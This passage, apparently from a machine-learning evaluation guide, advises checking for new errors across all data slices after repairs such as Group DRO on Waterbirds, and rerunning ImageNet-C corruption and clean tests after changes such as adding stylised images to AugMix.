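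The team should then count the negative flips in every other slice it knows about, including those that earlier repairs were meant to fix. For example, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 28 points, but finding the new errors would require checking the other groups of birds.

Both the corruption tests and the clean test need to be rerun after any repair, even one aimed at only one kind of photo. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding stylised photos to AugMix lowered the mCE from 68.4 to 64.9 but raised the error on clean photos from 22.4% to 25.2%. In plain error rates, the error on corrupted photos fell by about 3 percentage points, roughly as much as it rose on clean ones. The addition is therefore worthwhile only if at least half of customers' photos are as badly damaged as those in ImageNet-C.
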